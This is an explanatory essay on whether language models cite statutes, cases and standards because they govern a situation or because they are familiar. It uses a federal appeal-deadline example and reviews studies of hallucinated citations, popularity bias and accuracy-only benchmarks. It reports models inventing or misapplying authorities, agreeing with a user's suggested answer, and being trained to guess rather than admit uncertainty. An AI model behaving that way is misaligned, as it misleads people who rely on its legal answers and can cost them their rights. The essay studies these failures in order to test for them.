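# Do language models cite laws and standards because they apply or because they are common?

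## What makes a law or standard apply, and how a model comes to cite one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often support their answers to legal and technical questions by citing a statute, court decision, regulation, treaty or technical standard. Sometimes the cited authority governs the situation the user described, but sometimes it is only a familiar name on the right topic, and a different provision governs. The two kinds of answer can look the same. Most of the evidence about this problem comes from law, where courts have dealt with more than two thousand cases of bad AI-generated material. Researchers have studied technical standards much less.

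*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on how to evaluate legal answers, describes a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a chatbot whether there are 30 days to appeal. Suppose the chatbot says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule is real and sets a 30-day deadline for civil appeals. But the person has 60 days, because the next subparagraph, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), applies when a party is a federal agency, such as the Department.

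Someone who gets the wrong answer on day 45 may abandon an appeal that is still open. The opposite mistake is worse, because a person who relies on 60 days when the rule gives 30 loses the appeal altogether. The Appellate Rules Advisory Committee's *Report to Standing Committee*, written for a later amendment, notes that the rule's time periods are jurisdictional, so a court has no power to hear an appeal filed too late.

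### The conditions of applicability

A law or standard applies when it governs the situation at hand. Whether it does depends on several conditions, and changing any one of them can change the answer about the deadline.

Whether a law applies depends first on territory, which in a federal country includes the court system as well as the location. Rule 4 covers appeals from the federal district courts. If the same person had lost in a New York state court, New York's own rules would set the time to appeal, even if the two courthouses were on the same street.

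Whether a law applies also depends on the date. Under the 1940 edition of the United States Code, a party generally had three months to appeal, but a revision then cut the period to 30 days, according to the historical notes in Counsel Stack's *28 U.S.C. Chapter 133*, an online copy of the statute. A court decision can also stop applying when the text it interprets is amended. In *United States v. Ronald Conner*, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi) concluded that the 2011 amendments to Rule 4 and its parent statute had superseded a 1999 precedent on the 60-day period. The 1999 decision is still in the law reports, and a search for the topic will find it.

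Appeals from the same federal courthouse can have different deadlines, depending on whether their subject matter is civil or criminal. Under Rule 4(b), as printed in the Fourth Circuit's *Federal and Local Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2026), a convicted defendant has 14 days to appeal. An appeal over a writ of error coram nobis, a request to undo an old criminal conviction, counts as civil for this purpose, though a lay reader might call it criminal.

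The appeal period in the veterans' case depends on whether the agency is a party, and a case can involve both the government and a veteran without meeting that condition. The Justice Department, in guidance for its own lawyers, warns that the 30-day period applies when the government merely represents a private person, "such as a veteran". A model that had learned to associate veterans and the government with 60 days would get that case wrong. Government employees sued personally over their official work posed a harder problem, because a party might count on 60 days and a court might then find the act unconnected to federal duties. The Appellate Rules Advisory Committee added safe harbours to the rule for that reason. The longer period is secure if the United States represents the employee when the court enters judgment, or files the appeal for that employee.

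The provision that applies also depends on the procedural stage. If the person makes a timely request to the trial court for a new trial, the time to appeal starts only when the court disposes of that request. The person still has 60 days, but counting them from the original judgment gives the wrong deadline. On day 70, with no such request pending, the useful provision is Rule 4(a)(5) rather than either of the two subparagraphs. It lets the district court extend the time if the person applies within 30 days of the missed deadline and shows excusable neglect or good cause.

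Sources of law also differ in authority. The appeal deadline comes from a statute (section 2107 of title 28 of the Code) and from Rule 4. The Justice Department's guidance cites both and restates their numbers, but it does not bind courts. If the guidance contained a misprint, a judge would follow the statute and the rule.

Finally, two provisions of the same rank may both seem to fit. The veterans' case is a civil case, so subparagraph (A), read alone, covers it. The drafters resolved this by opening (A) with exceptions for cases under (B), for the post-judgment motions just described, and for prisoners' appeals. Where a text has no such clause, lawyers usually apply the maxim that a specific rule prevails over a general one. This condition is the easiest to miss when a reader or a program has only one provision and not the ones around it.

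### Binding and persuasive authority

A court must follow binding authority, but it may follow persuasive authority if the reasoning convinces it. The Fifth Circuit's published rulings on the 60-day period bind a federal trial judge in Houston, but one in Virginia, which is in the Fourth Circuit, can disagree with them. Dissenting opinions are persuasive at most, as are remarks a court made that weren't necessary to decide the case.

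Lawyers legitimately rely on persuasive authority when no binding source settles a question. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept an argument as sound if it states the current law accurately, marks the proposed extension as an argument and discloses contrary authority. They object to an answer that presents a dissent or an analogy as controlling law. A citation can therefore be right about whether an authority applies but wrong about how much force it has, or the reverse.

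### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

A technical standard, by contrast, usually gets its legal force from something outside itself. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish standards on everything from screw threads to information security, and nobody has to follow them merely because they exist.

A legislature or regulator can incorporate a standard into law. For example, a workplace safety regulation may require protective goggles to meet a named edition of a standard, and that edition then binds employers in the regulator's territory. If the standards body publishes a new edition, the old one normally stays in force until the regulator updates the reference, so the latest edition is not always the one that applies.

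A contract can also make a standard binding between two parties. For example, a hospital may require a software supplier to hold certification to ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. The supplier's competitors don't have that duty to the hospital because they haven't signed a contract with it.

Each standard also has a scope clause, which sets out the products, organisations or activities it addresses. The clause creates no obligation on its own, but it often determines what an obligation covers. If a contract requires compliance with "all applicable standards", someone has to read the scope clauses of the candidate standards to find out what the supplier has promised. ISO 13485, on quality management for medical devices, would cover a maker of infusion pumps but not a maker of a hospital's office chairs. ISO 9001, the much better-known general standard for quality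 management, could cover either, so it is easy to cite even when ISO 13485 is the relevant one.

### How a language model produces a citation

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the program on an enormous body of text, including web pages, books and legal documents, and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. They then train it further on example answers and its own graded attempts, so that it responds to questions instead of just extending them.

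A model generates a citation the same way it generates any other text. After "Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)", both "(A)" and "(B)" are possible continuations, and their probabilities depend on the facts in the user's question as well as on patterns in the training text. The calculation has no built-in step that looks up the rule or checks who the parties are. The same process can generate a correctly formatted case name, volume and page number for a case that no court ever decided. *Commit or Abstain* (Demir, 2026), a study of missing legal authority, draws on work by Kalai and colleagues to explain that such errors persist because a model that always guesses does better on tests that score only accuracy than one that admits uncertainty. A model therefore tends to cite something even when it has no good authority to cite.

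Researchers call an answer that comes from the trained parameters alone a closed-book answer. Many current products instead use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system first searches a collection of documents, such as the web or a legal database, and inserts the passages it finds into the text that the model continues. If the search returns the whole of Rule 4, the model can use the 60-day clause. If it returns only subparagraph (A), the model has a genuine source but still lacks the provision it needs. Retrieval reduces errors but does not eliminate them. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts the error rate for legal research tools of this kind at 17% to 33%, citing a study by Magesh and colleagues that counted incorrect and poorly grounded answers as well as invented sources.

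### Four questions about any citation

There are four questions to ask about a citation, and an answer can pass some and fail others. People who find a bad citation tend to ask only one of them, whether the source is real.

When a model cites an authority, we can ask whether the authority exists, whether it applies to the situation, and whether its text or holding establishes what the answer asserts. We can also ask whether the model used the authority to reach its answer, or reached the answer some other way and added the citation afterwards.

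The first three have different results for different replies to the person who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs:

| Reply | Exists? | Applies? | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, citing Rule 4(a)(1)(A) | Yes | No | Only for ordinary civil cases |
| 90 days, citing Rule 4(a)(1)(B) | Yes | Yes | No |
| 60 days, citing an invented appeals decision | No | No | No |
| 60 days, citing Rule 4(a)(1)(B) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

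The first reply cites what Taranukhin and Shwartz call a near-miss authority, a real source on the right topic that governs a slightly different situation. They treat existence, applicability and support as parts of a formal test of whether the law licenses a claim. In their example, the first reply would be correct if the Department were a private company and everything else stayed the same. With the third reply, by contrast, the person would meet the deadline, but a lawyer who copied the citation into a brief could face sanctions.

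No column covers the fourth question because the wording of a reply cannot answer it. The last reply is entirely correct, yet the model may have produced "60 days" from a memorised pattern and added the rule number because rule numbers usually follow such statements. How the model produced the reply makes no difference today to the person with a deadline, but it matters to anyone who wants to predict what the model will do when the facts change.

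### Fabricated and misused authorities in court

In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of AI-generated citations. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart on an international flight. The two sides disputed which deadline governed the suit, and Avianca argued that the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel, had run out. One of Mata's lawyers asked ChatGPT for decisions to answer that argument, and it supplied hallucinated citations, meaning citations to authorities that do not exist or whose names and references do not match.

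One of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", had the reference of an unrelated decision, *J.D. v. Azar*. The lawyer had looked for the full text of "Varghese", failed to find it and stood by the citation. Avianca's lawyers told the court that even the few cited cases they could locate "do not stand for the propositions for which they are cited". The fake "Varghese" opinion itself cited a real decision, *In re Rimstat*, with the correct name and reference, on how a bankruptcy affects the time limit. *Rimstat* concerns sanctions for lawyers' misconduct, and Castel found no discussion of the bankruptcy point in it.

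Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built the main public record of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use remained an allegation. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it had reached 2,334 by 23 November. Most involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks (2026) counts more than 800 involving licensed lawyers in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

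The total is still rising, but more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 new cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown largely to better models and tools, and also told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

That judgment may be fair for invented cases, but it is less reassuring about real ones. When Demir drew on the database in October 2026, it listed 2,203 matters, and in 933 of them, about 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. The categories overlap, as they do in *Mata*, so some of the 933 also involve fabrication. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

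The 933 matters are failures of support, the third of the four questions. They do not measure how often a model accurately describes a provision that does not apply to the case. These misapplied citations are also less likely to reach the database, because an opponent can easily object to a case that cannot be found, but noticing that a real provision does not apply takes someone who knows the related rule. Software helps mainly with detecting cases that do not exist. The Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, offers a tool that matches citations against more than 18 million in its collection. Hicks, writing for the organisation, says that a match shows only that a case exists. Checking whether the case supports the point still takes a careful reading.

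## The two explanations and the evidence that would separate them

If we say that a model cited Rule 4(a)(1)(B) "because it applies", or Rule 4(a)(1)(A) "because it is common", we are making a claim about what caused the citation. We cannot test that claim by reading the answer, however carefully.

Under the applicability explanation, a model cites a rule because the question contains facts that make the rule apply, such as a federal agency being a party. Under the commonness explanation, the model cites a rule because the rule's name appeared often in its pretraining data, and the facts in the question have little effect on the citation.

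Suppose a tester replaces the Department of Veterans Affairs with a private company and leaves the rest of the question alone, so that subparagraph (A) governs instead of (B). The citation should change too if the model cites provisions because they apply, but stay the same if the model cites them because they are common. A single correct answer can't separate the two explanations, because a model that cites (A) to a person who sued a private company might have cited (A) to anybody.

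### Why accuracy cannot settle the question

Common rules are often common because they govern many cases, so a model that ignores the facts and cites common rules can still score well on a legal test. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that the model uses the facts.

For example, the U.S. Congress found in the *Appeal Time Clarification Act of 2011* that the appeal deadline is 30 days for "most civil actions". In the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, people filed 4,991 civil appeals in cases involving the United States, leaving out one specialised appeals court. The website's *Table B-1A* lists 17,821 appeals in private cases for the same year. The United States was therefore involved in about 22% of these civil appeals, which gives a rough idea of what "most" means. A program that answered "30 days, Rule 4(a)(1)(A)" to every question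 would be right about 78% of the time on a representative sample. A program that checked the parties each time but made mistakes in 22% of cases would get the same score.

### How unevenly lawyers and judges cite

Models learn partly from legal writing, where a few authorities receive a large share of the citations. In *Network Analysis and the Law*, Fowler, Johnson and colleagues (2007) traced the citations among 26,681 majority opinions of the US Supreme Court. The median opinion received five citations from the court's other opinions and the mean was 9.1, but one opinion received 355.

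Citation counts are much larger when they include lower courts. Empirical SCOTUS's *Roberts Court Jurisprudence* (2023), using counts from the legal database Westlaw, puts *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* at about 325,000 citations, *Twombly* at 313,000, *Celotex* at 303,000 and *Iqbal* at 289,000. Few people outside the law have heard of these cases. They set the tests for throwing out a lawsuit at the start or deciding it without a trial, and judges restate those tests in many disputes. *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the famous decision on same-sex marriage, has far fewer citations because fewer cases raise its subject.

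Statutes show the same pattern. For *Prototype-Based Interpretability for Legal Citation Prediction*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) collected 175,741 court documents that cite the United States Code. The most frequent provision appeared more than twice as often as the next, and 15 of the top 20 were procedural. Three legal experts rated the relevance of four sample citations on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average was only 1.5. The experts explained that many frequent provisions, such as those on legal fees, have no bearing on the argument a court is making. Such provisions can therefore apply to a case without helping anyone decide it.

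Which authorities are common also depends on the type of text. HeinOnline (2018), a legal research database, ranked Supreme Court cases by how often court decisions cited them and, separately, by how often journal articles did. *Anderson* ranked first in court decisions, and *Brown v. Board of Education* ranked first in articles. Only *Miranda* and *Terry* were in the top 25 of both lists. *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation, ranked thirteenth in articles, though lawyers no longer rely on it. *Roe v. Wade* ranked second in articles, and the Supreme Court overruled it four years later.

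This unevenness may simply reflect which authorities are relevant. Fowler and colleagues treat each citation as a judge's implicit judgment that the earlier case bears on the dispute, which would make how often a case is cited a fair guide to its relevance. But Fowler and Jeon (2008), in *The authority of Supreme Court precedent*, acknowledge that judges sometimes cite a case in passing or because they disagree with it.

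Habit seems to play a part as well. *Generative Dynamics of Supreme Court Citations* (Schmid, Chen and Desmarais, 2020) models which earlier opinions each new Supreme Court opinion cites. Frequently cited opinions tended to attract more citations, even after the researchers accounted for subject area, age, author and whether the court had overruled the case, though the effect was not statistically significant in every year. If a new opinion cited a case that cited an older one, the odds that the new opinion also cited the older one rose more than sevenfold. Some of that is ordinary legal explanation, since describing a precedent often means describing the cases it relied on. The controls are also coarse, with only 14 subject areas, so some of the apparent popularity effect may be relevance that the data did not capture.

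*Copy-Paste Precedent* (Soucek, 2012) documents a clearer case of copying. Asylum law protects members of a "particular social group", and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had held that society must perceive the group as a group. In 2008 the court paraphrased this test in an unpublished order, *Romero v. Mukasey*, and the paraphrase suggested that members must have a trait other people can literally see. Unpublished orders do not bind later panels, yet the paraphrase had appeared word for word in eleven unpublished orders by April 2012. None of the court's thirty unpublished orders on the subject quoted the definition from its first binding decision. The court never cited *Romero*, so a count of citations would miss its influence.

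### What to compare a model with

Human citation habits are a poor standard for judging a model. A model that cites *Anderson* far more than other cases may be overusing it, or it may have been asked many questions about summary judgment.

Lawyers and judges often disagree about what to cite, too. Bennardo and Chew (2019), in *Citation Stickiness*, call a citation sticky if it appears in a party's brief and then in the court's opinion. Kirschenfeld and Chew (2021), in *Citation Stickiness, Computer-Assisted Legal Research, and the Universe of Thinkable Thoughts*, found that only 49% of the 7,552 cases that courts cited in 325 federal cases from 2017 were sticky. A SCOTUSblog analysis of 191 Supreme Court briefs describes citations as strategic choices and gives an example of opposing sides citing the same case for opposite propositions. Gardner (2020), in *Dangerous Citations*, argues that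 some judges pile up non-binding cases to appear more constrained than they are.

A fairer baseline is the share of test questions that each authority governs, which experts decide before the model answers them. This works best for questions with one right answer, such as when a filing is due. For an open-ended argument, experts would first have to agree on a set of acceptable authorities.

### Commonness as a prior

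Models almost certainly take some account of the question when they choose a citation. In *Context-Aware Legal Citation Recommendation using Deep Learning*, Huang, Low and colleagues (2021) trained programs to predict the next citation in decisions of the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Always naming the most popular authority was right 1.73% of the time, while the best programs, which read the preceding passage, were right about 66% of the time. Frequency still mattered, because the authorities that the best program never predicted correctly were almost all rare. These were small programs built for one task, and the preceding passage often paraphrases the source, so the 66% does not show that they used the facts of the case.

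The useful question is how much weight a model gives to the facts compared with its starting expectation, or prior. For a choice between a common rule and a special one, a simple formula expresses this:

log odds of the special rule = log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the odds that the special rule governs before the model takes account of a particular fact. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of that fact as evidence, is how often people mention the fact when the special rule governs divided by how often they mention it when the common rule governs. The number b is the weight the model gives to the fact, where 0 means no weight and 1 means the full weight it has in Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities.

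The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the 60-day rule governs one in ten questions about the appeal deadline, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that 95% of people with a 60-day case name a federal agency as their opponent, and 2% of people with a 30-day case do so, perhaps because they sued an agency's contractor and described it loosely. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.02, or 47.5.

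The log prior odds are −2.20 and the log likelihood ratio is 3.86, both in natural logarithms. Adding b times the log likelihood ratio to the log prior odds gives 1.66 when b = 1, or a probability of about 84% for the 60-day rule. When b = 0.3, the sum is −1.04, or about 26%, so the model would usually cite the 30-day rule even to someone who had told it the decisive fact. In this example, b has to exceed about 0.57 for the model to be more likely to cite the 60-day rule.

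A higher prior raises both probabilities, but not enough. With the 22% share from the court statistics as the prior and the same invented likelihood ratio, they are about 93% for b = 1 and 47% for b = 0.3.

Relying on the prior is rational when the question leaves out the relevant fact. Someone who writes only "I lost a federal civil case, how long do I have to appeal?" hasn't indicated who the other party was, so 30 days is the best single guess and also the safer one. A better reply would mention the 60-day exception or ask who the other party was. But if the user has named the Department of Veterans Affairs as the defendant, answering 30 days is an error because the 60-day exception applies.

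Commonness can also cause a wrong citation when b is 1. If the 60-day rule were so rare in a model's training text that the model's prior for it was 1% rather than 10%, giving the fact full weight would raise the probability only to about 32%. A tester can distinguish the two problems by asking the question many times with the fact and many times without it. The prior is the same in both versions, so it cancels out of the difference in log odds. A rise from 10% to 26% implies b = 0.3, and a rise from 1% to 32% implies b = 1. However, b only summarizes the model's behaviour and may not correspond to any single part of the model.

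### Three measures and where they fail

Paired scenarios differ in one fact that changes which rule governs, and a tester checks whether the model's citation changes too. The over-citation ratio is the share of answers that cite an authority divided by the share of scenarios that the authority governs. A ratio of 1 means the model cites the authority as often as it applies. Testers can also report accuracy separately for scenarios where the common rule applies and scenarios where the rare rule applies.

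Another invented example shows why overall accuracy needs these additions. Suppose the 30-day rule governs 90 of 100 questions and the 60-day rule governs the other 10. One model always cites the 30-day rule. Another uses the facts but gets one in ten questions wrong under each rule. Both score 90%, although the first gets all ten 60-day questions wrong and the second gets only one of them wrong.

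| Measure | Always cites the 30-day rule | Uses the facts, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the 30-day rule governs | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the 60-day rule governs | 0% | 90% |
| Over-citation ratio, 30-day rule | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| Over-citation ratio, 60-day rule | 0 | 1.8 |
| Pairs with both citations correct | 0% | 81%, if errors are independent |

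The ratio for the 60-day rule is 1.8 because the model's nine errors on ordinary cases are many compared with the ten cases that the rule governs, not because the model prefers that rule. The ratio can also hide errors. If each of two rules governs half the questions and a model always cites the wrong one, both ratios are 1 even though every answer is wrong. Some answers mention subparagraph (A) only to explain why it does not apply, so it is best to count only the authority that an answer relies on.

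To compare a model's accuracy on common and rare rules, a study must first decide which rules are common, and the answer can depend on where it counts citations. For example, the question in a discrimination suit against a school might be whether the judge can decide the case without a trial. *Anderson* governs that question, but a model might cite *Brown* because the suit is about schools and discrimination. *Brown* is cited in more journal articles than *Anderson*, according to HeinOnline, but in fewer court decisions. A study therefore has to name the text in which it counted, and ideally that text resembles the model's training data.

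Paired scenarios come closest to testing the causal claim, but a model can pass a simple pair by reacting to the Department's name, without having learned that party status matters. *United States v. Ronald Conner* discusses an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Eisenstein*, on cases in which the United States has an interest but is not a party, such as a suit that a private person brings on the government's behalf and the government declines to join. A question about such a suit would mention the United States repeatedly, but the limit is 30 days.

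Conversely, Justia's *United States v. Conner* (2018), a summary of the same Fifth Circuit decision, explains that the 60-day deadline applies if the government was a party to any one of several consolidated lawsuits, even if the appeal concerns a different one and doesn't involve the government. A good test would therefore separately vary whether the question mentions the government and whether the government is a party, giving four versions. It would also include pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the plaintiff's name, because if the citation changes with the name, the model isn't choosing it based on whether the law applies.

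### The argument from commonness

Someone who says that a model gave a particular wrong citation because the authority is common is relying on five premises:

1. The authority appears more often in the training data than the one that governs. The citation studies make this plausible for many authorities, but they count court opinions and journals, which are only part of what models learn from.
2. More exposure makes a model more likely to produce a name, other things being equal. Researchers have measured such effects directly, as the next section describes.
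3. The question included the fact that makes the other authority govern. If it didn't, the model may have made a reasonable guess.
4. The citation stays the same when that fact changes. Only a comparison between versions of the question can show this.
5. Nothing else accounts for the citation staying the same.

The last premise is usually the hardest to establish, because several other causes can produce the same wrong citation.

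One confounding factor is recency. *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (Black and Spriggs, 2013) found that the Supreme Court's citations to its own precedents fall by about 81% between a precedent's first and twentieth years. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Lee Epstein notes that more central precedents fade more slowly, but that this advantage tends to disappear after a decade or so. A heavily cited case may therefore also be recent, and a model could favour it for either reason. A tester can separate the two by comparing authorities with similar citation counts but different ages.

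Similar wording can also mislead a model. Subparagraphs (A) and (B) share most of their vocabulary, and an ordinary question about an appeal resembles both. In the veterans' decisions that Huang and colleagues studied, about 5% of a sample of 200 errors confused a regulation with the statute it implements, or were similar mistakes. Luo and colleagues found a related effect when they hid from their program the words that a passage shared with the text of the provision. Its score fell from 73.2 to 42.5 out of 100 on the 20 most common provisions, most of them procedural, but only from 65.9 to 57.7 on 45 non-procedural provisions. Their program had learned to match passages with the text of provisions, so a general-purpose model may depend less on shared words. Rephrasing a question without changing its facts is a simple way to check whether a model depends on its wording.

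The user may have suggested the answer. The person in the veterans' case asked whether there were 30 days to appeal, and a model that tends to agree with users would answer yes and cite the rule containing that number. A tester can remove the suggestion by asking "How long do I have?" and can also test a different one by asking whether someone who sued a private company has 60 days. If the model cites whichever rule matches the suggested number, commonness is not the main cause.

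Imitation of stock phrases is harder to distinguish from commonness, because the model repeats a familiar passage and the citation comes with it. The *Romero* paraphrase spread this way among human writers. Huang and colleagues likewise note that large blocks of standard text, citations included, recur across veterans' decisions. One check is to ask the model for the governing provision without the surrounding legal prose. If it then names the right one, the familiar passage probably produced the error.

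Finally, the model may never have learned the rarer rule. Commonness would still be part of the cause, since the model would have seen the rule too rarely to learn it, but changing the facts in the question could not make the model cite it. The model may also have learned the rule but not the condition that triggers it, which would show up as a low b in the paired test. A tester can ask, "What is the deadline when a federal agency is a party?", or put the full text of Rule 4(a)(1) into the question. If the model answers correctly or is given the text, and still cites subparagraph (A) to the person who sued the Department of Veterans Affairs, a failure to learn the rule does not explain the error.

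## How commonness shapes which authorities models know and name

Commonness can lead a model to cite the wrong authority in two ways. The model may never have learned the rarer authority that applies, or it may have learned it but still name the more common one. The evidence for the first is much stronger than for the second.

### Counting how often a model met a name

Most developers keep their training text private, so outsiders can only guess how often a name appeared in it, which is the model's pretraining exposure to that name. The developers of the OLMo models published all of their training text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched that text, which contains 7.4 trillion tokens, for the names and aliases of people, places, organisations, artworks and products. From a random sample of each type,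 they kept the 200 entities that appeared least and the 200 that appeared most, or 2,000 in all.

The researchers then asked two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which of two entities was more popular. They asked about each pair three times, took the majority answer and used the results to rank the entities. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each ranking with exposure, averaged over the five types. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Wikipedia page views serve as an outside measure of fame.

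| Ranking | All entities | Least mentioned | Most mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32-billion-parameter model | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The larger model's judgments correlated with exposure slightly more strongly than Wikipedia views did, and the smaller model's slightly less strongly. The correlations across all entities are high partly because the sample includes only the most and least mentioned names, which are easy to tell apart. Among the least mentioned names, every correlation is weak.

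Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than Wikipedia popularity. Their figures support a narrower claim, because each compares a ranking with exposure and none compares the models' rankings with page views. Exposure is also correlated with real fame, and a model could learn that someone is famous from a single sentence saying so. A firmer test would be to train two copies of a model on texts that differ only in how often a name appears.

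The five types did not include statutes or court decisions. A model could also judge that *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* is famous without tending to cite it where it doesn't belong. Still, the experiment makes one premise of the commonness explanation more credible, since the models' answers reflected how often names appeared in the training text.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) introduced a mathematical argument about rare facts and gave the fine in *Mata v. Avianca* as an example of the hallucination problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to cover questions, as well as answers such as "I don't know".

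The argument assumes that the training text contains no errors at all. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge of statements by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that is a poor judge in this sense will also write false statements, because it gives them too much probability. The researchers imagine testing the judge on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and prove that

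rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones. This ratio is small when a question has many possible wrong answers. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small.

A model can judge some statements only if it has seen the answer. For example, nothing else about a person predicts their birthday. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such questions a model will face using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a sample are about people whose birthday appears exactly once, then about 20% of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthday the sample never gave. A calibrated model will usually give a date for these people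 too, because the training text usually gave one for others, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

The model's error rate on birthdays therefore has a floor of roughly 20%. The facts that appear once are only used to estimate how much is missing, and the errors can all concern facts that never appeared. The full formula also allows for chance, which lowers the floor in this example to 18.9% with a billion training examples and 7.7% with a million, before subtracting any miscalibration. Models seldom make mistakes about facts that the text repeats often, such as Einstein's birthday.

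The volume and page number of a court decision are arbitrary, like a birthday, because nothing about a dispute predicts where a publisher will print the opinion. The argument about arbitrary facts therefore fits hallucinated citations well. It fits near-miss authorities less well, because the choice between subparagraphs (A) and (B) of Rule 4(a)(1) follows from the text of the rule and the identity of the parties. A model could still choose the wrong subparagraph even if both appeared thousands of times in its training data.

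### Why later training keeps the guesses

The floor applies only to a model that has had no training after pretraining. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to all others never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers don't train models to behave more like this because most tests score only accuracy, which rewards guessing. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit.

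A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment. Four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic answered 4,326 factual questions twice and withheld the answer when the two attempts disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who ranked models by accuracy would have rejected the change. The researchers propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, a guess raises the expected score only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

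This kind of scoring should also favour common authorities, although the two papers don't discuss that. A model that cannot tell which rule governs gets its best expected score by naming the rule that governs most often. A model that always guessed 30 days, which is right for about 78% of civil appeals, would average 0.78 points per question if only right answers counted, and still 0.12 points under the three-point penalty. Penalties would therefore discourage invented cases more reliably than they would discourage wrong guesses at a common rule.

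### When the popular answer is wrong

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, used multiple-choice questions to test whether models favor popular answers. Each question had one right answer and three wrong ones, and the researchers varied only the wrong ones, which they drew from a pool written by GPT-4o. In the "popular trap", all three wrong answers had more Wikipedia page views than the right answer. In the reverse control, all three had fewer. In the baseline, the wrong answers were drawn at random.

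The researchers tested 22 open models on four sets of questions and several stronger models on one set, MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts. The table gives the percentage of MuSiQue questions that six of the models answered correctly. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Baseline | Popular trap | Reverse control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
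| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

Abdallah and colleagues rely heavily on the correlation between being right and choosing a popular option, which averaged −0.864 in the trap and +0.202 in the reverse control across the 22 open models on MuSiQue. But the design produces most of this contrast. Every wrong answer in the trap is more popular than the right one, so a program that chose letters at random would also pick a more popular option whenever it made a mistake. In the reverse control, it would pick a less popular option whenever it made a mistake.

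Accuracy is a better measure of bias, and it hardly changed for the first three small models. Gemma-2-9B was more accurate in the trap version than in either of the others. The researchers suggest that some very famous wrong answers are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. That would not help a model rule out a legal near miss such as subparagraph (A), which is closely related to a question about an appeal deadline.

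The effect is clearer in the stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.6 points lower in the trap than in the reverse control, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.2 points lower. The effect could also arise if the popular wrong answers were more plausible. The researchers found only a weak correlation between popularity and plausibility, below 0.24, though GPT-4o had supplied both the answers and their plausibility scores.

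They also tried to separate choice from knowledge. Five of the open models first answered the MuSiQue questions without options. For the questions they got right, they then had to pick the answer from a list with well-known wrong options. Together they chose correctly in only 52% of these 1,529 cases. This suggests a bias in choice, but small models can also lose points because of the multiple-choice format, so the fair comparison is with their scores on the same questions when the wrong options are obscure.

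Another version made "None of the above" the right answer. Overall, the models chose it only 11% of the time and chose the most popular name 34% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 3.2% for Qwen2.5-7B to 68.6% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MuSiQue. This version resembles a legal question for which none of the familiar authorities is right, and most of the models tended to pick a name instead of abstaining.

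### What the models of 2023 knew about court decisions

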